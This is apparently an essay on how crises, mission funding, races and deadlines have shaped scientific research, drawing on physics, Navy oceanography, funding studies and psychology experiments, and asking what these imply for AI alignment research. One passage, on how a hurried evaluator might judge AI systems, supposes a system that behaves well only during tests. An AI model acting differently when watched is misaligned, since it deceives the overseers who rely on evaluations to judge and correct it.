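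The theorem later turned out to be useful. In 1991 Artur Ekert showed how two people could use pairs of particles to agree on a secret key. An eavesdropper who measures the particles in transit gives them definite values and pulls the average back towards 2, so the users can detect her by checking Bell's limit. Quantum information, the study of how to compute and communicate with quantum systems, also has other origins, and its most famous algorithm, which Peter Shor found in 1994, does not depend on Bell's theorem. But Shor's algorithm could break widely used codes, so defence and intelligence agencies became major funders of the field. They were now paying for research that had grown partly out of questions pushed aside during the boom their predecessors funded. In 2022 Clauser shared a Nobel Prize with Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger, who had carried out later tests.

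Physicists could have found the theorem much earlier, since its algebra is elementary and Bohm's 1951 textbook described a suitable pair of particles. But the practical benefits would not have arrived much sooner, because they also required lasers, good photon detectors and a theory of computation. A physicist who chose particle theory over foundations in 1955 made a reasonable choice, given how much particle theorists went on to discover.

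### Military need, class size or philosophy

The Pentagon did not ask anyone to stop teaching the uncertainty principle properly. Some historians have suggested that wartime projects taught physicists to calculate results and ignore the rest, but Nordheim does not fit this explanation. He had directed the physics division at Oak Ridge, one of the sites that made material for the bomb, and was about to work full-time on the hydrogen bomb. Kaiser also checked whether the growth of industrial jobs was responsible, and found no link between the kind of course students took and whether they later went into industry.

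Class size fits the record of teaching better than military funding does. The best evidence comes from comparing courses within the same decade, when almost all academic physics ran on military money, so that money can't explain why one professor taught differently from another. This is still only a correlation, and small departments may have hired a different sort of teacher. The return of essay questions in the 1970s is weaker evidence, because military funding and enrolments fell at the same time. Military need also helped create the large classes, so the two explanations don't really compete. The government wanted more physicists for the Cold War and paid to train them, which crowded the classrooms and changed what professors taught.

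Enrolments can't explain why so few people had listened to Hermann in 1935, or why Bell had to pursue his interest as a hobby in Europe. In Britain, the launch of Sputnik produced no special surge in physics. Part of the reason for this neglect was that many physicists thought Niels Bohr and his circle in Copenhagen had already said all that was needed. N. David Mermin, a graduate student at Harvard in the 1950s, remembered his professors telling him that foundational questions were "frivolities" that would cost him his PhD, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How Einstein Lost the Battle To Explain Quantum Reality*. The same passage suggests that the real orthodoxy was indifference to these questions. Richard Feynman told his graduate class that they were "not necessary for the further development of physics".

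But philosophy alone doesn't explain the change after the war. Oppenheimer agreed with Bohr on the main points, yet he still took his students through repeated attempts to evade the uncertainty principle so they could see why each one failed. The most likely explanation is that physicists had a ready-made answer before the war, and large classes then took away students' chances to find it unsatisfying. The neglect of foundations therefore began as premature closure, and mission pressure made it worse.

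### The Navy and the deep ocean

Oceanography depended even more than physics on a single patron, the US Navy. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), Naomi Oreskes argues that Navy money enabled and restricted research on the sea.

The thermocline, a layer in which the temperature falls quickly with depth, bends sound, so a submarine can hide from sonar beneath it. The Navy paid oceanographers to study the layer, which led them to ask what keeps it in place. Henry Stommel and Arnold Arons proposed that cold water sinks in a few places near the poles, spreads through the deep ocean and rises slowly almost everywhere else, where it balances the heat mixing down from the surface. Because the Earth rotates, this slow rise makes deep water in the middle of an ocean drift towards the poles, so the water leaving the poles must travel in narrow currents along the ocean's western edge. Stommel predicted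 such a current flowing south beneath the Gulf Stream, and in 1957 British and American oceanographers found it using floats that drifted at depth. In Oreskes's account, the Navy's practical problem drew attention to something that almost everyone else had ignored.

The Navy had little interest in marine biology. In the 1990s, oceanographers wanted to measure the warming of the oceans by timing sounds sent across them, since sound travels faster in warmer water. The public worried that the sounds would harm whales, so the scientists had to investigate that risk first. They had little earlier research to draw on because such studies had not fitted the Navy's mission, as Watkins and Ohnesorge explain in a review of *Science on a Mission*. The lack of research was convenient for the Navy, whose own equipment might have been harming the animals.

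The Navy also classified detailed measurements of the sea floor. Oreskes argues that this slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, because scientists could not discuss the evidence openly. Some scientists avoided the restrictions by publishing maps too coarse to reveal the underlying measurements.

Not every gap of this kind was a clear loss. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich wanted to look for giant squid with *Alvin*, a submersible the Navy had paid for, but the Navy was not interested. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* notes that the first underwater images of a live giant squid were not taken until 2004. But the Japanese scientists who took them used a baited camera, and Aldrich might well have found nothing with *Alvin*. The submersible did help biology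 in 1977, when geologists exploring hot springs on the sea floor, with no biologist among them, came across whole communities of unknown animals.

Oceanographers often said they had painted their projects blue, meaning they had pretended their basic research had naval uses in order to get money. Oreskes thinks they more often painted them white, by later denying the influence of military needs that had shaped their work. Some who worked with Navy money remember being free to propose what they liked, with officials adding the military justification. Both accounts could be accurate, because a funder can leave every physical oceanographer free to choose their projects and still shape oceanography by supporting few biologists.

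### The same pattern in alignment

Alignment could repeat this pattern even as the field grew and its methods worked on current systems. A basic question could drop out of teaching and hiring before anyone had answered it or given a good reason to dismiss it. For example, newcomers might stop learning about the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor, although nobody had solved the problem or shown that real AI systems will never face it. The disappearance would not by itself show that the field had made a mistake, because physicists had good reason to stop asking about the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light.

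Someone could look for the pattern much as Kaiser did, by comparing reading lists and student projects across years, and by comparing large training programmes with small ones in the same year. If foundational topics declined as programmes grew, and no new result explained the decline, that would suggest distortion. It would also suggest distortion if supervisors avoided a question mainly because a newcomer couldn't finish a project on it in three months, which was roughly Berkeley's objection to Good's work.

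The people involved can see part of this as it happens. White's *Research and National Security* (*Physics Today*, February 1950) observed that the scientists most in demand for applied projects were often the best prepared to contribute fundamental ideas. *Physics, physicists, and security* (Phelps and Pollard, 1956) openly stated that a great part of American physical research had been related to national security for fifteen years. Physicists knew who was paying, but they could much less easily tell what they would otherwise have asked, and students could not notice the absence of questions they had never encountered.

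Asking researchers about their motives may not help much either. Oreskes suggests that many oceanographers shared the Navy's anti-communism and so took its priorities for granted. Philanthropists concerned about extinction fund many alignment researchers. Researchers who share that concern could also take their funders' priorities for granted, and would sincerely report that nobody had influenced their choice of problem. The few who object may have built their careers on the old question, which makes them easy to discount. They may also be wrong, since nobody in 1955 could have shown that work on the foundations of quantum mechanics would produce a testable theorem rather than another thirty years of argument.

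American physicists had a chance to return to the questions they had set aside because the war they were preparing for never came, and because the funding boom ended while people who remembered those questions were still teaching. If the shorter forecasts for advanced AI are right, alignment researchers may not have a quiet decade to notice what they left out.

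## Quantitative studies of crisis research, directed funding and races

Kaiser's evidence on physics teaching came from a few courses that he knew in detail. Economists and government analysts have instead counted thousands, and sometimes millions, of patents, grants and papers. Two American agencies made early attempts in the 1960s by tracing useful technology back to the research behind it. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether that research had been aimed at a practical need.

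### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know what the money had produced. *Project Hindsight* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 20 military systems, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a night-vision scope. Teams of specialists looked for ideas in each system that its predecessor had not used, and asked the engineers where they had got them. They then asked each person named the same question until they reached the originator. They identified 710 "events", each made up of a new idea and the first work that tested it.

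Most of the events began with a practical need, and 61% were aimed at the requirements of a specific system. Chalmers Sherwin, who launched the project, and Raymond Isenson, who directed it, reported in *Science* in 1967 that 9% of the events were science rather than technology. Two events, or 0.3%, were basic research with no application in view.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of such research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique. According to a comparison of the two projects in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2019), the main result was that about 70% of the TRACES events were "non-mission" research,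 meaning research not done for a practical purpose.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| What it traced | 20 military systems | Five innovations |
| How far back it went | 1945 | The 1850s |
| Events with no application in view | 0.3% | About 70% |

The starting dates account for much of the difference. In the TRACES data, non-mission research peaks 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The Navy introduced Polaris in 1960, so if its history was similar, the non-mission research behind it peaked between 1930 and 1940. Hindsight's teams did not look at anything before 1945. The TRACES history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, and most of its events are in the 1930s. A study that started in 1945 would have missed nearly all the events in that history.

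Each study's result suited its sponsor's budget, and a longer window isn't necessarily fairer. Almost any technology depends on curiosity-driven research if you go back far enough; Hindsight's engineers, for example, used Newton's laws. The article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends the shorter window, suggesting that basic science may contribute relatively less over time, so that later studies would need ever longer windows to get the TRACES result. It also notes that military and civilian technologies may differ.

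A more basic weakness of both studies is that they traced only technologies that worked. Neither counted the research that led nowhere, so we can't tell whether practical or curiosity-driven research succeeds more often. The counts also treat all events as equal. The transistor, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine notes was one of Hindsight's few scientific events, counts for no more than a minor improvement to a fuse. In its own preface to Hindsight, the Defense Department warns that the study "did not examine the role of basic science".

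The delays between research and use are probably more useful than the percentages. Hindsight found that basic research on an assigned problem reached a weapon after about nine years, while some undirected research took 20 or more. If alignment had similar delays and ten years remained, theorists who started from a known problem might just finish in time, but most of the undirected research that could still help would already have been done. The delays might be shorter for alignment, though, because theorems don't need the years of manufacturing that weapons do.

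Hindsight also found that about 41% of the new ideas it identified for the Lance missile, and about 60% of those for Minuteman II, came after development had started. A project under way can therefore generate much of what it needs, even if it also relies on older knowledge that Hindsight ignored. This complicates Vannevar Bush's view that wartime successes came from a backlog of earlier science. The teams also found that a significant number of important scientific contributions came from people who were not the recognised experts. In the cases they examined, the successful researcher had broken with colleagues who doubted the approach, moved elsewhere and found new money. The department concluded that every field needs several sources of funding. An urgent field with only a few funders could easily lose such people.

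### What wartime contracts left behind

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush ran during the war, signed 2,254 contracts with 461 firms, universities and other contractors, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected all of these contracts and the resulting patents. Their data are much less selective than stories about Wald or radar, because the data include projects that failed, such as the attempt to make synthetic penicillin.

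They compare clusters, each of which is one field of technology in one county. For each cluster they calculate the share of patents between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD funded, then track total patents from 1930 to 1970. Before the war, patenting followed the same trend in clusters that would later have large and small OSRD shares. Afterwards, a cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By then the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

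The whole country was at war, so people in the funded and unfunded clusters presumably felt much the same urgency. The clusters differed in money, and in the researchers, equipment and contacts it brought. We can't learn from this comparison whether urgency made anyone more inventive.

Urgency helps make the comparison fair, because OSRD's first condition was that a project should help win the current war. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, for example, because it saw rockets as weapons for a later war. If officials had instead picked the technologies with the best commercial future, those clusters might have grown anyway. The deadline steered research before anyone knew which choice would be more valuable in the long run.

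Most of the later growth came from new firms that started in the funded clusters and existing firms that moved in, rather than from OSRD's contractors or patents that cited wartime inventions. It did not depend on further government money. Most of the benefit came after the emergency, as Lamb's measurement of the hydrogen atom did. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the MIT Radiation Laboratory, electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back when it ended, and by 1960 had reached ten times their prewar level.

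The whole effect came from counties that were already in the top 5% for patents in the 1930s, and clusters with little OSRD funding fell behind after the war. Some of the gain may therefore have come from inventors and firms moving. Gross and Sampat also find that after the war, American patents in the most heavily funded technologies grew over 50% more than British and French ones, so moves within America can't be the full explanation. But some of that difference may be due to the bombing of Britain and France and the occupation of France. If the pattern carries over to alignment at all, a sudden increase in funding would most help the parts of the field that already have strong centres, and agent foundations has few of them.

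### The cost of changing subject

A crisis pulls researchers away from the topics they know. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes tries to do the same with funding, by publishing a request for applications on a topic it wants studied. The economist Kyle Myers compared about 450 of these requests with scientists' existing work and looked at who applied.

According to a summary by the American Economic Association, scientists were much more likely to respond to targeted grants if the topic was close to their own. In a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation in topic, which he called a "qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), again finds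 large switching costs. It adds that more productive scientists pursue these grants, a selection effect that may more than make up for the expense.

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, points out that these costs need not mean that anything is wrong, since expertise takes years to build and scientists reasonably want a good reason to give it up. But he knew of no grant that paid scientists just to refocus their laboratories, and he worried that some were stuck on poor topics as a result. Alignment has something like such a grant in programmes such as MATS, which support newcomers while they learn the field. Concern about extinction may also lead people to switch topics for much less money than the NIH would have to spend, but Myers's data cover only the response to grants, so they can't confirm this.

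Persuading people to move doesn't make them good at the new subject. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied about 26 million papers and more than a million patents to see how people do when they change direction. They measured the size of a change by the journals an author cites. Let $r$ list how often the author's papers from the previous three years cite each journal, and let $n$ be the same list for the new paper. The pivot is

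$$\Phi = 1-\frac{r\cdot n}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert n\rVert},$$

which is 0 if the paper cites journals in the same proportions as before and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose a neuroscientist's recent papers cite a neuroscience journal 40 times and a general journal 30 times, and her new paper cites the general journal 30 times and a virology journal 40 times. Her pivot is $1-900/2500$, or 0.64.

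Hill and colleagues found that 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the papers furthest from it. This gap appears in almost every field and has grown over five decades.

People may change subject because their work is going badly, which would make pivots look worse than they are. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at changes prompted by outside events. Some researchers had to move after journals retracted papers they had been building on, and their new work also had less impact the further they moved. COVID-19 drew scientists from many fields to one urgent problem. Papers on the pandemic had an unusually large impact on average, but those by scientists who had moved furthest from their earlier work had less.

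The pandemic comparison mixes the effects of haste with those of a new and important topic, although the authors it compares all faced the same crisis. Richard Jung and colleagues looked more directly at haste in *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (2021), comparing 686 clinical papers on COVID-19 with 539 earlier papers from the same journals. The COVID-19 papers took a median of 13 days to get through the journals, compared with 110 days for the earlier papers, and scored lower on standard checks of their methods. Publishing them may still have been right, because a rough report on twenty patients can be useful when doctors know almost nothing about a disease.

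It may similarly be right to make a pivot that lowers your chance of success. On the figures above, a hit is about 3.4 times as likely when researchers stay close to their previous work as when they make the largest pivots. If only hits mattered, the largest pivots would make sense only when a hit on the new problem was worth at least 3.4 times as much as one on the old problem. Many people who enter alignment because they are concerned about extinction think it is worth far more than that. Some large pivots also succeed despite the lower average, and a field may need only a few of them.

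In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the study wrote that the benefits of pivoting needed more attention, that the rewards might come later, and that journals are a questionable way to measure distance between subjects. Such a delay matters most for foundational work, since an early count of citations would have classed even Bell's theorem as a failure.

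Part of the penalty may come from how insiders treat newcomers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty as early as admission to PhD programmes at a single American university, where applicants from more distant subjects did worse. Having a recommender who published in the new subject cut the penalty by roughly three quarters, though the reduction was statistically significant on only two of the study's three measures. Committees may take such a letter as proof that the applicant is serious. If so, a good mentor could help a newcomer to alignment by getting people to read their research, even without making them better at it.

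### Longer grants and room to fail

Frequent review is also a kind of deadline, one that researchers can face without a crisis. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints researchers rather than paying for particular projects. At the time, it appointed them for five years, was fairly lenient at the first review, and phased out funding if it didn't renew them. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, required a detailed plan with preliminary results, and could end abruptly.

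Because the institute picks exceptional scientists, Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers. They gave more weight to the award winners whose records most resembled those of the investigators, then measured how each group's output changed.

The preferred estimate is that appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least cited earlier work, after allowing for the papers' age, and they took up new topics more often. This is roughly what you'd expect from people taking larger risks, and it fits the argument that short deadlines push researchers towards safe questions.

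However, the institute's investigators got generous funding and a famous name along with longer terms and more freedom, and the study can't separate the effects of these. The funding is harder to rule out, but the name by itself may not matter much. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Azoulay and two other colleagues found that appointment was followed by only a small, brief rise in citations to papers the investigators had already published.

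The biologists also had no reason to think that the world would end before their second review. A longer grant removes a deadline that the funder created, which is an easy improvement if the funder loses only some supervision, but it can't remove a deadline that comes from the progress of AI. A funder who expects to have ten years could still support a theorist for five without asking for results every few months. Elite biologists may also use such freedom better than beginners would, so the result supports long grants for people with a track record more strongly than long grants for everyone.

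### Racing to publish a protein

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied how rivalry affects the quality of research in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, often by firing X-rays at a crystal and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. A team can publish after a quick fit or spend longer improving it, but another team may then publish the same protein first.

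Here is a simplified version of their argument, with invented numbers. Suppose the quality of a structure after $m$ years is $1-e^{-km}$, rivals finish first at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, and whoever comes second gets nothing. If a perfect structure is worth $V$ to the scientist, she chooses $m$ to maximise

$$V\,e^{-\lambda m}\left(1-e^{-km}\right).$$

Quality at the best stopping point is $k/(k+\lambda)$. With $k=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, she works for nearly ten months and reaches 80% of full quality. If more rivals raise $\lambda$ to 2, she stops after four months at 50%.

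The answer doesn't depend on $V$, so a protein's importance doesn't by itself make the researcher hurry. But more important proteins attract more rivals, which raises $\lambda$, so we should expect the most important structures to be the most rushed.

Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. They estimated how promising each structure would have looked in advance by predicting its citations from what was already known about the protein. The archive records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the structure. It also includes quality measures, such as how well the model fits data the team held back from the fitting. More promising structures attracted more competition, and teams completed them faster but at lower quality.

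Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of important proteins might be worse just because those proteins are harder to solve. They looked at large consortia whose scientists had funding to solve many structures and cared less about publishing first. The link between importance and poor quality was weaker in this group, which suggests that rivalry explains a good part of the link. They estimated that improving the rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971.

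The rush may be partly a mistake even from the scientists' own point of view. In a related paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that the team that lost a race still got about 45% of the combined citations, a smaller loss than the biologists they surveyed expected. People can evidently hurry to meet a deadline even when missing it would hurt them less than they fear.

The formula also fits a theorist without rivals who believes that each year brings some chance $\lambda$ of a catastrophe. She too should stop early and accept a rougher result. But the consequences for everyone else are very different. If a rival publishes first, the world still gets the structure, so much of the hurry only changes who receives the credit, whereas if a real deadline is close, a rough result may be the only one anyone gets to use. Hill and Stein's evidence is therefore a good argument against needless races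 between alignment researchers, but a much weaker one against working quickly in response to rapid AI progress.

### What a study of alignment would have to measure

None of these studies measured fear of catastrophe, or even asked researchers how much time they thought they had. Quantitative work on alignment research has so far produced mostly counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, used a broad definition of safety and found about 30,000 papers on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. This count indicates the field's size but not how urgency affected researchers' work.

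A better study could take advantage of researchers having changed their forecasts at different times. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 persuaded some that advanced AI was closer, while others had thought so for years. The study could survey researchers every few months and check whether those who began to expect advanced AI sooner then dropped questions that take a long time to answer. People who change their minds quickly may differ in other ways, but comparing each person's work with their own earlier work would control for some of those differences.

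Judging the results would be harder. Hill and Stein could test whether haste lowered quality because a protein has a definite structure, which X-ray data constrain. A computer can check the proofs in a theory of when an agent should trust its successor, but it can't check whether the definitions capture the kind of trust we need. Patents wouldn't help, since mathematical results such as Shannon's formula for entropy can't be patented. Citations would mostly show what other alignment researchers found useful at the time, and if urgency had distorted the whole field's sense of what is useful, it would have distorted the citations in the same direction.

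## Experiments and personal accounts of thinking under pressure

Economists who study science can only study existing deadlines, whereas psychologists can set a deadline and randomly choose which volunteers have to meet it. Any difference that follows between the two groups of volunteers must come from the deadline or from chance. But most of the volunteers are students who will never think about the problem again after the experiment.

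### Time pressure and the first answer

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers in Israel. They studied when people stop considering alternatives to a judgement they have made, a form of premature closure they called freezing. They varied the time pressure on participants and how much participants expected their answers to be evaluated, which gave them a reason to fear a mistake.

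People tend to give too much weight to what they first learn about a stranger, so good news followed by bad leaves a better impression than the same news in the opposite order. Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, reports an experiment in which time pressure strengthened this bias and having to answer for the judgement weakened it.

Another experiment used a task that the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had developed, in which people compare the chances of simple and compound events. Suppose that 90% of the balls in a bag are red and you draw seven times, putting the ball back each time. The chance that all seven are red is

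$$0.9^7\approx 0.48.$$

People usually guess higher, because they start from 90% and don't come down far enough. If only 10% of the balls are red, the chance of drawing at least one red ball in seven attempts is

$$1-0.9^7\approx 0.52.$$

Here people start from 10% and guess too low. Time pressure generally made both errors larger, and accountability made both smaller.

These errors matter for choosing research. A plan with seven steps, each 90% likely to work, has about a 48% chance of success. Seven independent long shots, each with a 10% chance, have about a 52% chance of producing at least one success. If the result carries over to research, people in a hurry will overrate the long plan and underrate the long shots. Foundational research often looks more like the set of long shots, at least to a funder who can support several people with different ideas.

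Whether the result carries over depends first on whether it is solid. Kruglanski's book gives the direction of these effects but not their size. It lists several later experiments in which the bias towards first impressions again grew under time pressure or something similar, but he co-authored all of them. There is stronger independent evidence that the underlying error exists. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues had dozens of research groups repeat 13 psychological findings, and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number, was among the most reliable. Klein and colleagues did not test whether hurry makes anchoring worse.

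### Fewer guesses and more confidence

Kruglanski attributes these results to a need for closure, the desire for a firm answer to a question, whatever that answer is. *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), his paper with Donna Webster, divides this need into a wish to reach an answer soon and a wish to keep it. Time pressure can produce the need, as can noise, boredom and tiredness.

In a 1987 experiment, Ofra Mayseless and Kruglanski showed people photographs of parts of ordinary objects, such as a comb or a toothbrush, enlarged and taken from odd angles. Participants listed everything the object might be and then chose the most likely one. The experimenters told one group that intelligent people form clear-cut opinions, told a second that intelligent people recognise objects correctly, and told a third neither. The first group listed the fewest possibilities and the second listed the most.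 No one had to rush, so the experiment tested the effect of wanting a definite answer, which a deadline may produce, but not the effect of a deadline itself.

People with a stronger need for closure also tend to be more confident, even though they have considered less. Kruglanski thinks this is because they have fewer rival answers in mind to make them doubt the one they chose. This combination is bad for a research group because funders and newcomers rely partly on the members' confidence to judge its work.

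The need for closure also changes what evidence people look for. In a 1988 study, participants had to decide whether someone was an architect. Those with a high need for closure preferred to ask about typical features of architects, such as an interest in visual beauty. Those trying to avoid closure preferred questions that would distinguish an architect from, say, a painter, who might share that interest but not the architect's mathematical ability. Alignment researchers face a similar choice. Polite and helpful answers are typical of an AI system with good aims, but a system that behaves well only during tests would also give them. A hurried evaluator may settle for such answers instead of looking for evidence that distinguishes the two systems.

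Tiredness had a comparable effect in a 1996 experiment by Webster, Linda Richter and Kruglanski. Psychology students played a personnel manager and said which documents they wanted to read before judging an applicant. Students who had just sat a final examination asked for fewer pages than those who came before or after an ordinary class. This would support Salamon's advice against giving up sleep for a problem that is years away. But research on mental fatigue has replicated poorly. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment on whether a short effort of self-control weakens the next one, and found an effect close to zero. The two results do not conflict, because an examination is a much longer effort than the task in that experiment, but one study of tired students is weak evidence.

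Kruglanski writes that neither an open mind nor a closed one is healthier in itself. Someone who never stopped collecting information would never act. A theorist also has to settle on some definitions before she can prove anything.

### Threat and rigid groups

A research field could be inflexible as a group even if its members were individually flexible. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that threat has the same effect on individuals, groups and organisations. Under threat, they take in less information, a few people at the top gain control, and everyone falls back on the response they know best. When a group blames an outside enemy and expects to win, its members rally round their leaders and play down unusual opinions.

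Staw and his co-authors drew on earlier research instead of running an experiment, and the part of their case about individuals relied largely on stress studies from the 1940s and 1950s. They allowed that the familiar response may be the right one when conditions are changing slowly. Rigidity does damage when conditions change so much that past experience no longer applies, which is roughly what alignment researchers expect from advanced AI.

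They also thought the effect reverses if a group blames its own failings for the threat or does not expect to win. Its members then lose confidence in their leaders and begin to disagree. This makes the theory hard to apply to alignment, where some people blame the AI companies, some blame the field's own weak ideas, and quite a few expect to lose. The theory could predict either conformity or quarrelling, and one could find examples of both.

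Later research has not settled this. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of work and found that researchers had often used the theory without keeping to its assumptions, and still needed to establish which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. Some narrower evidence does fit the theory. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* describes three studies of groups that disagreed about a decision. Members who experienced the disagreement as a threat held on to their first opinions more rigidly and processed information in a more biased way than members who experienced it as a challenge. Amabile and Conti (1999) followed a large technology company through a round of job cuts. Creativity and most of the working conditions that support it declined during the cuts and recovered modestly afterwards. But employees who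 fear for their jobs are in a different position from researchers who fear for everyone, and the company's managers were making the cuts on purpose.

The essay *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes something like this group pressure in alignment. Its author met a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be easy. Whenever he said so, people asked whether he was really more than 99% certain, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. The author accepts that a 1% chance of an enormous loss matters a lot. But if no plausible change of mind can affect what people do next, they have little reason to examine the evidence. A reader replied that most informed people do not expect alignment to be easy. This is a fair point about the researcher's forecast, but it does not answer the complaint about how people received it.

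### Motives, deadlines and creative work

In *Motivation and Creativity* (1985), the psychologist Teresa Amabile tested how motives affect creativity. She asked 72 young adults who were seriously involved in creative writing to write two short poems each. Before the second poem, one group ranked reasons for writing that had to do with enjoyment, such as liking to play with words. Another group ranked outside reasons, such as impressing teachers or getting a good job, and a third group ranked no reasons. Experienced poets then judged the poems without knowing which group each writer was in.

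The first poems were about equally good in all three groups. The second poems were clearly less creative in the group that had just thought about outside rewards. Those who had thought about enjoyment did not do significantly better than the group that had ranked nothing, perhaps because writers already write for pleasure. It is surprising that a few minutes with a questionnaire had any effect, which is a reason to want a sample larger than 72 people before believing the result. None of the outside reasons involved harm to someone if the poem was bad. Concern about extinction resembles those reasons only in being a reason outside the activity.

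Later reviews have complicated the claim that outside rewards damage creativity. In a 2012 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies), Kris Byron and Shalini Khazanchi found that rewards tend to increase creativity when people know they must be creative to earn them. The effect seems to depend on what people think they have to do to get the reward.

Amabile and her colleagues studied time pressure at work by asking 177 employees on 22 project teams in seven American companies to fill in a diary every working day. They collected more than 9,000 entries. *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), by Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer, reports that people were about 45% less likely to think creatively on the days of greatest time pressure, judging by their diaries. The effect lasted into the next two days. Yet the employees generally rated themselves as more creative on the days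 when they were under pressure.

Some people, however, did think creatively under great pressure, and they tended to feel that they were on a mission. They believed that the work was important and the deadline real, and they could concentrate on one problem for much of the day without interruption. The article compares them to the engineers who had to improvise an air filter for the crew of Apollo 13. Most people under pressure instead went from one meeting or small crisis to another, and felt as if they were on a treadmill.

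This finding is probably the most relevant to alignment of any in these studies, but it supports urgency only when people can concentrate, which urgency tends to prevent. A theorist who believes in her deadline may do well in a quiet office, but she can't concentrate if she spends the week on grant applications, newcomers' questions and reactions to the latest AI model. The diaries also don't establish that a sense of mission caused the ideas, because work that is going well may itself make people feel they are on a mission. People may also have been too busy on the worst days to write their ideas down.

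*The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity*, a 2010 meta-analysis of 76 experiments by Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian, found that the effect depended on the kind of stress. People who expected a little evaluation were more creative than people who expected none, but those who expected a lot were less creative. Stress that people could not control reduced creativity, and the less control they had, the worse they did. An individual theorist has almost no control over when advanced AI arrives but a good deal over which lemma to attempt next, and nobody has tested which of these would affect her creativity more.

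Amabile's writers considered enjoyment and outside reasons separately. In *The Necessity of Others Is the Mother of Invention* (2011), Adam Grant and James Berry studied how enjoying a task and wanting to help others together affect creativity. They surveyed security officers and employees of a water treatment plant, and ran an experiment with students, with roughly a hundred people in each study. In all three, enjoyment was more strongly linked to higher creativity ratings when people also wanted to help others. Their explanation is that such people try to see a problem from someone else's point of view, so their ideas are useful as well as new. A 2016 meta-analysis by Dong Liu and colleagues found that enjoyment and the wish to help each contributed independently to creativity.

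These ratings came mostly from supervisors, who may value usefulness more than a mathematician would. A water plant employee can also ask a colleague what would help, while a theorist cannot ask the people she hopes to save which definition of trust they need.

In *What Makes Them Tick?*, Sauermann and Cohen (2010) used a survey of more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with PhDs in American industry to compare how much each person valued various features of a job with how many patents they had applied for. Those who cared most about intellectual challenge, independence or money applied for more patents, while those who cared about job security or responsibility tended to apply for fewer. Longer hours also went with more patents, but motives seemed to affect patenting mainly through something other than the number of hours worked, presumably how people used them.

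The result for money suggests that curiosity is not the only motive that produces good research. But successful inventors may come to care more about challenge and pay because they get plenty of both, and patents are a poor measure of theoretical work. The survey also covered the desire to contribute to society, which Sauermann and Cohen do not single out in their summary, but it did not cover fear of a catastrophe.

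### Ideas dropped because nobody can say what they are for

Some alignment researchers say they have seen urgency damage their own thinking. The best-known account is *Please don't throw your mind away* (2023), an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on agent foundations at MIRI. The essay is a conversation with a newcomer who is studying machine learning because it seems useful. Tsvi asks whether anything has struck him as fun lately. The newcomer remembers a video of an octopus making strange swirling movements, and immediately suggests that it might have been a mating display or a way of looking like something larger. He loves animal behaviour but says he has not thought about it recently because he has been trying to learn machine learning.

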